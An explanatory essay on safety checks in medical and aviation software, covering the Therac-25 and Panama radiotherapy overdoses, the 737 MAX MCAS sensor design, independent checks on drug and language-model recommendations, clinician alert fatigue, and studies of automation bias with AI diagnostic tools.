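Panamanian prosecutors charged three of the institute's physicists with homicide by imprudence, for allegedly changing the treatment protocol without their supervisors' approval, according to *Panama charges technologists with manslaughter* on the medical imaging news site AuntMinnie. In November 2004 a court sentenced two of them to four years in prison, barred them from their profession for seven years, and acquitted the third. Baseline, a technology magazine, called the offense involuntary manslaughter. *The low cost of lives*, a later report in the newspaper La Estrella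 de Panamá, said that a judge had replaced the prison terms with fines. It also listed the third physicist among those convicted, which contradicts the earlier accounts unless a higher court had reversed the acquittal.

In the United States, a 2003 injunction stopped the manufacturer, Multidata, from making and distributing radiation therapy devices. AuntMinnie's *Panama to review employee sanctions following nuclear accident* (2001) reported that, even before the trial in Panama, patients and physicians had objected to the health ministry's penalties because they thought these unfairly singled out individual operators when the procedures were more to blame. The IAEA's findings support much of that complaint. The physicists adopted a new method without testing it, but the institute had no written procedure requiring a test, and the program gave no sign that anything was wrong.

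### The 737 MAX: one sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It did this when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too steep.

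The airplane had two of these sensors, but a faulty signal from one could activate MCAS. On the Indonesian airplane, the faulty sensor was a replacement that someone had miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the sequence in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). When the pilots corrected the movement with the electric trim switch and then released the switch, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. After several repetitions, the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevator, the control surface they normally use to raise the nose.

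Boeing had designed an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but on the MAX it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. Even then, the alert would only have informed the crew, because MCAS did not use the comparison.

The official accounts agree that reliance on a single sensor was a problem. An FAA (2020) safety directive identified the danger to be corrected as repeated nose-down commands caused by a single erroneous input. Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, put more weight on Boeing's management and the FAA's weak oversight, and rejected the idea that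 any one failure explained the crashes. The FAA had an interest in a technical explanation because it had certified the airplane. Ethiopia had also not finished its investigation when the FAA published its summary.

Boeing's redesign compared the readings from both sensors and prevented MCAS from activating on a faulty one. It also limited MCAS to one activation for each high-angle event and made it stop while the pilots could still control the airplane's pitch. A joint review by the FAA and Boeing found an extremely unlikely computer failure that would have required a quick response from the pilots. The FAA decided that safety after a foreseeable stabilizer failure must not depend on how fast the crew reacted, so Boeing added a monitor, working across the two flight control computers, that could shut down erroneous stabilizer commands.

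When the airplane's two sensors disagree, something is wrong, but the software can't determine which reading is right. The comparison is still useful because the software can respond safely by leaving the stabilizer alone.

### An interlock for a recommendation

An independent interlock can switch off a radiation machine's beam. The nearest equivalent for decision-support software is a check between the advice and the patient, made when the software displays the advice, when a clinician places an order, or when a pharmacy or pump delivers the drug. Four kinds of check are possible.

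| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose limit | A dose many times too large | The wrong drug at a normal dose |
| Pharmacist review | Conflicts with the chart, the diagnosis or other drugs | Errors in the record the pharmacist reads |
| Second calculation | Arithmetic and data-entry errors | A wrong choice of treatment, correctly calculated |
| Rule check on a language model's answer | Forbidden combinations, known allergies, doses out of range | Anything no one has written a rule for, including a drug the model should have suggested |

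An independent check can be much simpler than the system it guards. Recognizing that a Therac-25 patient should not receive 100 times the prescribed dose does not require a precise calculation. A rule that flagged any treatment time more than 50 percent above the usual one would have caught the doubled times in Panama, though not the patient who received 10 percent too much. A short rule is also easier to verify than a complicated program and less likely to contain the same mistake.

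However, a crude check works only when bad advice looks extreme. A sepsis tool might recommend fluids for a patient who would do better on a drug to raise blood pressure. Both are ordinary treatments at ordinary doses, so no limit would stop the recommendation. Such errors have no obvious interlock, so protection has to come from evidence that the tool's advice is good.

To run a rule check on a language model's answer, a program first extracts the drug, dose, route and frequency from the text. It then retrieves the patient's weight, kidney function, allergies and current medicines from the hospital record. Finally, it compares both sets of details against a table of limits that pharmacists maintain, and either releases the answer or holds it back.

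Extracting the dose from the assistant's answer is the weak point. If the model writes "the usual dose", there is no number to check. If a second language model does the extraction, it may misread the answer and pass a dose the clinician never sees. One remedy is to make the assistant put its recommendation into fixed fields, and to use those same fields for the check, the screen and the order. Otherwise the screen could show one dose and the order contain another, similar to the mismatch at Tyler.

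### When two checks count as two

Someone might enter the weight of a 20-kilogram (44-pound) child as 44 kilograms. If the child needs a drug at 15 milligrams per kilogram, the correct dose is 300 milligrams, but the software recommends 660. A second program divides 660 by 44, gets 15 milligrams per kilogram, and approves the dose. The two programs could come from different companies and contain no faults, but they fail together because they use the same weight. Comparing the weight with the child's age, or having a nurse weigh the child again, might catch the error.

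Even a small shared source of error can greatly increase how often two checks fail together. Suppose each check misses 5 percent of dangerous recommendations. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same recommendation 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose that 1 percent of dangerous recommendations come from a wrong entry in the record that defeats both checks. Each check still misses 5 percent overall, but both now miss the same recommendation about 1.16 percent of the time, more than four times as often. Bringing that figure below 1 percent would require a different source of data, because improved programs would still rely on the same wrong entries.

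A check can also lose its independence when it relies on the same model, or a similar one, as the system it checks. A hospital might ask a language model to review its own advice, or ask another model trained on much of the same text. If both learned the same outdated dosing rule, the reviewer would approve the mistake. A fixed table of limits should be less prone to that error, though a check against it may still rely on the same faulty record. Human checks can fail in the same way. In Panama, two physicists checked each chart, but both accepted the program's treatment time.

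Hospitals can measure how often two checks miss the same errors. They can prepare 1,000 recommendations with known dangerous errors and run both checks on all of them. If each check misses 50 and the misses are unrelated, only two or three errors should get past both. A dozen would suggest a shared weakness, and those cases might show what it is. The test covers only the errors people think to include, which was also the problem with the audit in Panama.

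A check must also keep working when the system it guards fails. If a dose limit runs inside the recommending software, a crash or a bad update could disable both. Running the check in the pharmacy system would keep it working through such a failure, provided that system does not skip the check when the recommending software fails to respond.

### What blocking costs

Stopping the Therac-25 was usually safe. A patient who missed a session could come back, and the Chicago students lost only time when the fuses blew. Even so, when the FDA advised against routine use in 1987, it allowed treatment, with extreme caution, if an individual patient's need outweighed the risk.

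The same conflict arises every day in hospitals, because withholding a drug can be as dangerous as giving it. A *hard stop* blocks an order with an alert that the clinician cannot simply dismiss. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly hard stop in a randomized trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert was meant to keep clinicians from ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase the risk of bleeding in patients taking warfarin. It prevented more of these orders than usual practice did, but the trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment that some patients needed.

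That result covers one pair of drugs, and a trial that counts orders cannot show whether the bleeding the block prevented outweighed the harm from delay. But it shows that a block can change prescribing as intended and still hurt people. A hard stop is easiest to justify when almost no patient could need the blocked order, as with a dose many times the maximum. For combinations that are sometimes justified, clinicians need a fast way to get an exception, preferably from someone who can review the patient's record afresh.

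Blocking also encourages workarounds. The four-block limit in Panama was a restriction of the program rather than a safety feature, but it conflicted with a treatment that an oncologist wanted. The physicists worked around it by using the program in a way that nobody had tested. A clinician who cannot order a drug under its usual entry might likewise type it as free text, where no rule would check it.

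Withholding a recommendation usually does less harm than blocking an order. If a rule check suppresses a language model's answer, the physician can still examine the patient, consult a reference or a pharmacist, and prescribe. Suppressing the answer is about as close as advisory software comes to switching off the beam. It is safe only while clinicians can manage without the advice, and in an emergency, waiting for the advice also delays treatment.

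## Warnings that clinicians learn to dismiss

Most alerts in hospital software let the user proceed, so they protect patients only if the user pays attention. Therac-25 operators had seen so many harmless error messages that they no longer expected one to matter.

### Malfunction 54 and the "P" key

When the Therac-25 detected a fault, it stopped in one of two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. A "treatment pause", for supposedly less serious faults, kept the prescription in place and let the operator resume treatment by pressing "P" for "proceed". Leveson and Turner report that an operator could do this up to five times before the machine forced a reset.

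Some of the messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. According to an FDA memo, the operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. Neither manual indicated that a malfunction could endanger a patient.

The Therac-25 stopped often. A radiation therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Most had nothing to do with patient safety, and technicians or the hospital physicist would get the machine running again. She had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

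Under those conditions, pressing "P" was a reasonable habit. If an operator had spent ten minutes investigating each of 40 stops in a day, the clinic would have lost almost seven hours of treatment time. As far as the operators knew, resuming treatment after a stop had never hurt anyone.

Because of this habit, operators turned the beam on again after an overdose. At Hamilton in July 1985, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "H-tilt" and "no dose". The operator pressed "P" four times, and the display showed no dose each time. The machine then forced a reset, and a technician found nothing wrong with it. At Tyler in March 1986, the operator saw "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 dose units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" as the patient was getting up from the table to find help. At Yakima in 1987, the operator pressed "P" once after the machine paused.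 AECL's measurements suggested that each attempt delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so the second doubled the overdose.

A sheet attached to the Tyler machine described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low, so an operator couldn't tell from the message whether the patient needed more radiation or a doctor. The machine also responded to the fault with only a pause, which suggested to the operator that the fault was minor.

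After the Hamilton overdose, Gordon Symonds, head of advanced X-ray systems at Canada's radiation regulator, recommended that any dose-rate malfunction force a full reset, which would remove the operator's option to proceed. The regulator asked AECL to make the change in November 1985, but AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. The lower limit did not prevent the accidents at Tyler and Yakima, where the operators pressed the proceed key only once.

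Even after the Tyler deaths, AECL proposed keeping the pause for some dose-rate and beam-tilt faults. The FDA refused because it regarded the dose-measuring system as a safety interlock. Under the final plan of July 1987, the operator had to re-enter the whole prescription after any interruption related to dose measurement, and AECL replaced the codes with understandable messages.

### How much the interface mattered

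Although the error messages are among the best-known details of the case, Leveson and Turner did not think a confusing screen killed the patients. They wrote that the interface had attracted a lot of attention but "was really a side issue in the accidents".

At Tyler, the beam delivered its overdose in under a second and the error message appeared afterwards, so no wording could have saved the patient in the second accident there. The operator saw Malfunction 54, heard the patient moaning, and went straight into the treatment room. The patient died three weeks later.

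The error messages also affected what happened between accidents, so they were more than a side issue. Nobody at Tyler understood Malfunction 54 after the first overdose, and staff kept treating patients with the machine for the rest of that day. A message that mentioned a possible overdose might have kept the machine out of use until someone found the fault, and the second patient might have lived. This is far from certain, though, because AECL's engineers could find out what the code meant, and one of them reportedly still told the clinic that an overdose was impossible.

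Leveson and Turner criticized interface features that made the machine easier to use but less safe, such as letting operators correct a mistake without reentering the prescription. Leveson later generalized this, writing that actions that keep a system safe should be easy and actions that can lead to a hazard should be hard. The Therac-25 did the opposite, since operators could continue after an unexplained fault by pressing one key but had to retype everything if they reset the machine. Leveson found similar problems in newer safety-critical systems she reviewed. Some let operators turn off alarms without any indication on the screen, so a new operator would not know the alarms were off.

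### How often clinicians override alerts

Doctors who order drugs electronically face a similar stream of interruptions. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues' review of the early research, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

Newer figures look similar. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8 percent, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

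The number of alerts helps to explain why clinicians dismiss them. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told the public broadcaster WHYY that doctors received 30,000 to 40,000 drug interaction alerts a month. According to WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, the monitors in his hospital's intensive care units produced 2.5 million alerts a month, or almost one every second.

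Researchers call the result *alert fatigue*, which Ray and Wilson (2026) define as dismissing alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant. They point out that the field lacks clear criteria for identifying it. An override rate alone cannot measure it, because a clinician may have a good reason to override an alert.

Clinicians sometimes override an alert because they plan to check something before acting on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, but in 650 of those overrides they said they would measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible steps before changing a prescription, if the clinicians took them.

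Clinicians are right to override other alerts because they appear at the wrong time or to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one alert that prompted physicians to verify a new patient's home medicines but could appear before the pharmacists had finished their part of the job. Another was meant for staff admitting patients to the hospital but also interrupted outpatient clinicians who opened the record.

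Reviewers have to read the charts to find out how many overrides are mistakes. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), shows that some of the variation depends on the type of alert. Between 63 and 100 percent of overrides of drug allergy alerts were appropriate, compared with 27 to 87.5 percent for alerts about kidney function.

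*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines drug interaction alerts in more detail, at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, but from 2009 to 2011 clinicians still overrode 60 percent of the rest. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68 percent of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to real risks. The risk was serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to too much serotonin, in 34 cases and heart damage in 26. Because the sample came from the clinicians who overrode alerts most often, the error rate among other clinicians may have been lower.

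A single bad override can be fatal. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a woman who took digoxin, a heart drug. Her list of home medicines gave the dose as 0.0625 without a unit, and nobody checked it properly. When she moved to a rehabilitation facility, her orders listed ten times the correct dose. The doctor there correctly converted the wrong figure from milligrams to micrograms and ordered 625 micrograms a day instead of 62. The pharmacist's computer warned that this exceeded the maximum daily dose. Hospital policy required the pharmacist to call the doctor, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling. The patient received the overdose and died.

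### The arithmetic of a sepsis alert

Even an alert that looks accurate can be wrong most of the time. Suppose a hospital uses a risk score to screen 1,000 inpatients for sepsis, and 50 of them have it. The score has a *sensitivity* of 80 percent, which means it flags 80 percent of the patients with sepsis, and a *specificity* of 85 percent, which means it gives no alert for 85 percent of the patients without sepsis.

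- True alerts: 50 × 0.80 = 40
- Missed cases: 50 − 40 = 10
- False alerts: 950 × 0.15 = 142.5, or about 143

The *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct, is 40 ÷ (40 + 142.5), or 22 percent. Almost four out of five alerts are false because there are 19 patients without sepsis for every patient who has it. If only 1 percent of patients had sepsis, the same score would produce 8 true alerts and about 149 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 5 percent.

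The hospital can change the threshold at which the score triggers an alert. The table below assumes that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, set to match the example.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | Missed cases | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 72.5% | 45 | 5 | 262 | 15% |
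| Original | 80% | 85% | 40 | 10 | 143 | 22% |
| Higher | 60% | 94.8% | 30 | 20 | 50 | 38% |

As the alert threshold is lowered, each additional patient found comes with more false alerts. Moving from the highest threshold to the original one finds ten more patients, with about nine false alerts for each. Moving from the original to the lowest finds five more, with about 24 false alerts for each. The extra alerts may still be worthwhile, since a missed case of sepsis can kill and a false alert might waste a few minutes.

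However, the calculation assumes that clinicians respond to every alert. Suppose they act on 90 percent of alerts at the highest threshold, where more than a third are correct, but on only half at the lowest. They would then treat 27 patients with sepsis at the highest threshold and only 22 or 23 at the lowest, even though the lowest detects more cases. A hospital therefore needs to know how its own staff respond to alerts before it can choose a threshold, and the developer's accuracy figures do not measure this.

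Real alerts can perform worse than the one in this example. A score may be less accurate in a new hospital than its developer reported, as happened with a widely used sepsis model from the medical records company Epic. A correct alert may also add nothing if the team is already treating the patient.

### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013 a UCSF hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ times the intended dose of an antibiotic. Wachter, who worked there, interviewed the people involved and described the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The boy had a rare genetic disease and was in the hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He regularly took the antibiotic, Septra (trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole), and should have received one 160-milligram pill.

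Salber (2015), in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, a review of the book, explains how the order went wrong. The error then passed through several more people and machines:

1. A resident physician entered the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A pharmacist asked her to change the order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams.
2. The ordering screen kept the unit from the previous entry. She typed "160", meaning the total in milligrams, and the software read it as 160 milligrams per kilogram.
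3. The software displayed overdose alerts. In Wachter's account, both the resident and the pharmacist dismissed them.
4. A robot prepared the pills, so no pharmacist had to count out 38½ of them.
5. The nurse, who was filling in on an unfamiliar ward, thought the dose was strange. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then scanned the barcode on the first pill. The computer confirmed the dose.
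6. The boy took all the pills. His mother had told him that he would probably have to take a lot of them before the procedure.

The patient later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). A few hours after taking the pills, he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived.

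Reading milligrams as milligrams per kilogram multiplied the boy's dose by his weight in kilograms, so 38½ pills implies that he weighed about 38.5 kilograms. The same mistake would give a 70-kilogram adult 70 times the right dose. No legitimate order for this drug would come close to that, so an order that large is a good candidate for a hard stop.

The nurse's scan could not have revealed the error because it compared the pills with the order, and the order was wrong. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that the nurse wondered whether the boy was in a research program, which would have explained the dose. Wachter thought people had become so used to the computer being right that they deferred to it.

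The alerts at UCSF correctly warned clinicians about the problem, but the clinicians dismissed them. Clearer wording would have helped them less than it would have helped the operator at Tyler, who saw a vague code that could have meant an underdose. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports that UCSF's own investigation found many faults in its systems, including alert fatigue.

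Wachter told The World that he believed electronic records and barcodes made care safer on balance, so he would avoid a hospital without them. He would also avoid one that had just installed a new computer system.

### Fewer and better alerts

One remedy is to sort alerts by severity and interrupt clinicians only for the serious ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialist hospital that divided its prescription alerts into three levels. Staff stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2 percent of those with a warning, and 0.99 percent of those with only a reminder.

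The reminders made up 42 percent of all alerts but accounted for only 1.3 percent of the prescriptions stopped. If the hospital removed them, about 500 more questionable prescriptions would go through. Whether it should remove them depends on how dangerous those prescriptions were, which the counts do not measure.

Tiers also work only if dangerous events are assigned to the right one. The Therac-25 had two tiers, suspend and pause, and its software put massive overdoses in the lower one, pause. A hospital can make the same mistake when it downgrades a category of alert to reduce interruptions. In the 2026 study, prescriptions for an inappropriate condition were more likely to go through because staff had set the alerts for them to the reminder level.

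Another approach is to show an alert only to doctors who have a specific reason to see it. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined a warning for patients whose genes make them break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers slowly. It appeared 2,361 times between 2020 and 2024, roughly nine times a week. Clinicians accepted it 63 percent of the time, far more often than they accept typical interaction alerts. The yearly rate stayed between 60 and 66 percent, with no sign that clinicians were learning to ignore the warning.

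Clinicians accepted only 40 percent of the alerts for patients who had taken this kind of drug before. They accepted 912 of the remaining 949 alerts, or 96 percent. They seem to have been considering the patient's history rather than responding automatically, although having taken a drug before does not prove that another course is safe.

Systems could use the same kind of history to remove some alerts altogether. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) looks for records showing that a patient has tolerated a drug despite a listed allergy. The paper argues that false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. If so, removing false allergy alerts could also help patients with real allergies.

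There is much less evidence on whether any of this helps patients. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven randomized trials and one other study, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians would change their prescribing, but they did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The death rate was 0.14 percent with alerts and 0.07 percent without, but deaths were so rare that the difference could easily be due to chance.

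Interaction alerts may still be useful despite these results. The estimate for harmful interactions is compatible with anything from a 44 percent reduction in the odds to a 34 percent increase. The studies also compared alerts with no alerts, so they cannot show whether a smaller, better-chosen set would do more good.

A trial would have to be large to answer that question. If 1 percent of patients suffer a serious drug interaction and better alerts could reduce that to 0.8 percent, researchers would need about 35,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than one and a half times the number in all eight studies combined, and a trial that randomized whole wards or clinics instead of individual patients would need even more.

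## Relying on a clinician to catch a wrong recommendation

A drug alert gives a clinician a chance to correct a human mistake, but when the software's own advice is wrong, the clinician has to correct it and is often the last safeguard before the patient. The Therac-25 also relied on people to notice its errors, yet it gave them very little evidence of them.

### What the operators could see

Before a treatment, the Therac-25 operator set the field size and machine angle by hand in the treatment room, then typed those values at the console with the rest of the prescription. The program displayed "verified" if the two sets of values matched. Leveson and Turner report that the operator at Tyler saw this message in March 1986, just before the first overdose there. Her entries did match, but the check apparently did not cover the beam settings that the program had already sent to the hardware,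 which were wrong.

After the beam shut off, the operator's best evidence was the dose display, which showed 6 units, about 3 percent of what she had requested. That reading was too low by a factor of at least 3,000 because the ion chambers had saturated. According to an FDA memo, the program did not alert the operator when this happened. A low reading could therefore mean that the patient had received too little radiation or far too much, and operators had been taught that an overdose was almost impossible.

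The operator could not see or hear the patient during the first accident because the video and audio links to the treatment room were down. The intercom was working again by the second accident, and she went in to the patient instead of restarting the beam.

Examining the patients afterwards did not show whether they had received an overdose, because radiation injuries take time to develop. At Kennestone the patient told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was impossible. The patient's skin showed no marks yet. About two weeks later the hospital's physicist noticed a matching red area on her back, as though a burn had gone through her body.

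At Yakima in December 1985, a woman's hip reddened in parallel stripes. The staff considered her chemotherapy, the heating pad she slept with, and the slotted trays that held the shielding blocks as possible causes. They X-rayed the pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. They recorded the cause as unknown. The physicist later wrote that they had not suspected an overdose because AECL had recently added safety devices to the machine.

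For about three months in 1985, some users had a check that did not depend on the console. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL asked four American clinics to visually confirm before every treatment that the ion chamber was in position. It dropped the request after changing the turntable's position switches. This check, like the turntable interlock that AECL added later, might have prevented the second Yakima overdose, but not the two at Tyler.

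These cases support Leveson and Turner's principle that operators cannot check a machine without a way to detect its errors. Clinicians who use decision support usually have one, and researchers have tested in experiments how well they use it.

### What wrong advice does to a diagnosis

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, despite contrary evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), studied it in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms. With each image came a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review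 of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have done without advice. The suggestions were wrong 30 percent of the time. Users of a good tool, which would be wrong much less often, would have less reason to doubt it, so the effect of a wrong suggestion could be stronger in practice.

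Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 of 30 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. The nine readers were spread over three groups, so one unusually independent expert could account for much of that difference.

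*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern among 20 radiology residents who assessed written breast-imaging cases. Those with more training had about one-eleventh the odds of being misled by a wrong AI estimate, though the small sample makes that figure uncertain.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested a model with a systematic bias. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half of them saw explanations along with the AI's predictions. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy was 4.4 percentage points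 above the baseline with a standard model and explanations, and 11.3 points below it with the biased model.

Those clinicians saw a prediction automatically. A physician can choose whether to consult a language model, and might do so more critically after training. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research, reports that about 70 percent of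 the participants consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 percent of cases with flawed ones.

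These averages include three cases in which both groups had the same good advice. If the errors lowered reasoning scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with no advice.

### When the advice is right

Correct advice can improve decisions just as strongly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below the baseline. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 percent or less. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise accuracy from 60 percent to about 94 percent.

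In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants diagnosed strep throat remotely. They identified an average of 10 percent of the infected patients with a conventional prediction rule, and 60 to 62 percent with advice from an AI model and some supporting information.

A good model does not guarantee such a gain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over ordinary references, although GPT-4 did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement. The researchers also saw signs of overreliance in their own experiment, in which a voice-based assistant made suggestions during a simulated consultation.

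Whether a tool helps overall depends partly on how often it is wrong. As a rough calculation from Jabbour's figures, suppose a hospital's model works like the standard model for most patients but like the biased one for a particular group. Clinicians' average accuracy would rise as long as that group made up less than 28 percent of patients (4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 11.3)). If it made up 10 percent, average accuracy would rise by about 2.8 points. But accuracy for that group would still be 11.3 points lower than without the tool, and a hospital that looked only at the average would miss the drop.

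### Skills that fade

Clinicians who rely on a tool may also become worse at the task they are supposed to check. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help find polyps. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than before its introduction. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the decline.

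Trainees might never learn to catch a wrong recommendation. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that skills emergency doctors have to learn, such as thinking of possible diagnoses, putting the life-threatening ones first, and changing their minds as new information arrives, may weaken if trainees use a language model as an answer engine. Much of the support for this warning comes from opinion articles and surveys, so the danger is plausible but not well measured.

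Even a skilled reviewer gets little practice at catching errors when the tool rarely makes them. A clinician who gets 20 recommendations a day from a tool that is wrong once in 200 times will see about one error every two working weeks. By contrast, half the cases in the flawed arm of the Qazi trial contained an error. A hospital could have clinicians do some of their work without the tool, to maintain their skills and measure any decline, but the patients they see in those sessions would lose whatever benefit the tool provides.

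### Attempts to improve the check

Explanations do not reliably help clinicians catch wrong recommendations, even though seeing the reasoning could reveal a flaw. In Jabbour's experiment, explanations did not offset the harm done by biased predictions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. In the strep throat study, participants detected about the same share of infections whether they saw the model's general performance, the features behind its result, or an explanation by example.

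The paper on medical education also notes that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to verify. This suggests that a quick way to check the answer would help more than a longer explanation. A language-model assistant that recommends a dose could show the relevant line of the guideline beside the patient's latest kidney result, so a physician could compare them in a few seconds.

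Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each output is, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Suppose a tool produces 1,000 readings, 900 with 95 percent confidence and 100 with 60 percent. If those percentages are accurate, 45 of the confident readings and 40 of the doubtful ones are wrong. A clinician who rechecked only the doubtful readings could find almost half the errors with a tenth of the work of rechecking them all, but would miss the 45 errors among the confident readings.

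A model's stated confidence also helps a clinician only to the extent that it is accurate for that clinician's patients. A model with a hidden bias may mislead clinicians most when it reports high confidence. The Therac-25 likewise displayed an exact dose of 6 units without indicating that its sensors were past their measuring limits.

Clinicians can also record their own answer before they see the machine's. This keeps the first judgment independent, but it takes time and does not settle who is right when the two answers differ. Suppose a clinician is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis 80 percent of the time and a model 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 percent of cases, and the model will be right in 69 percent of those. If the clinician always kept the first answer or always deferred to the model, the final answers would be no more accurate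 than those of one of them alone. The disagreement is most useful as a reason to get more evidence, such as another test or a colleague's opinion.

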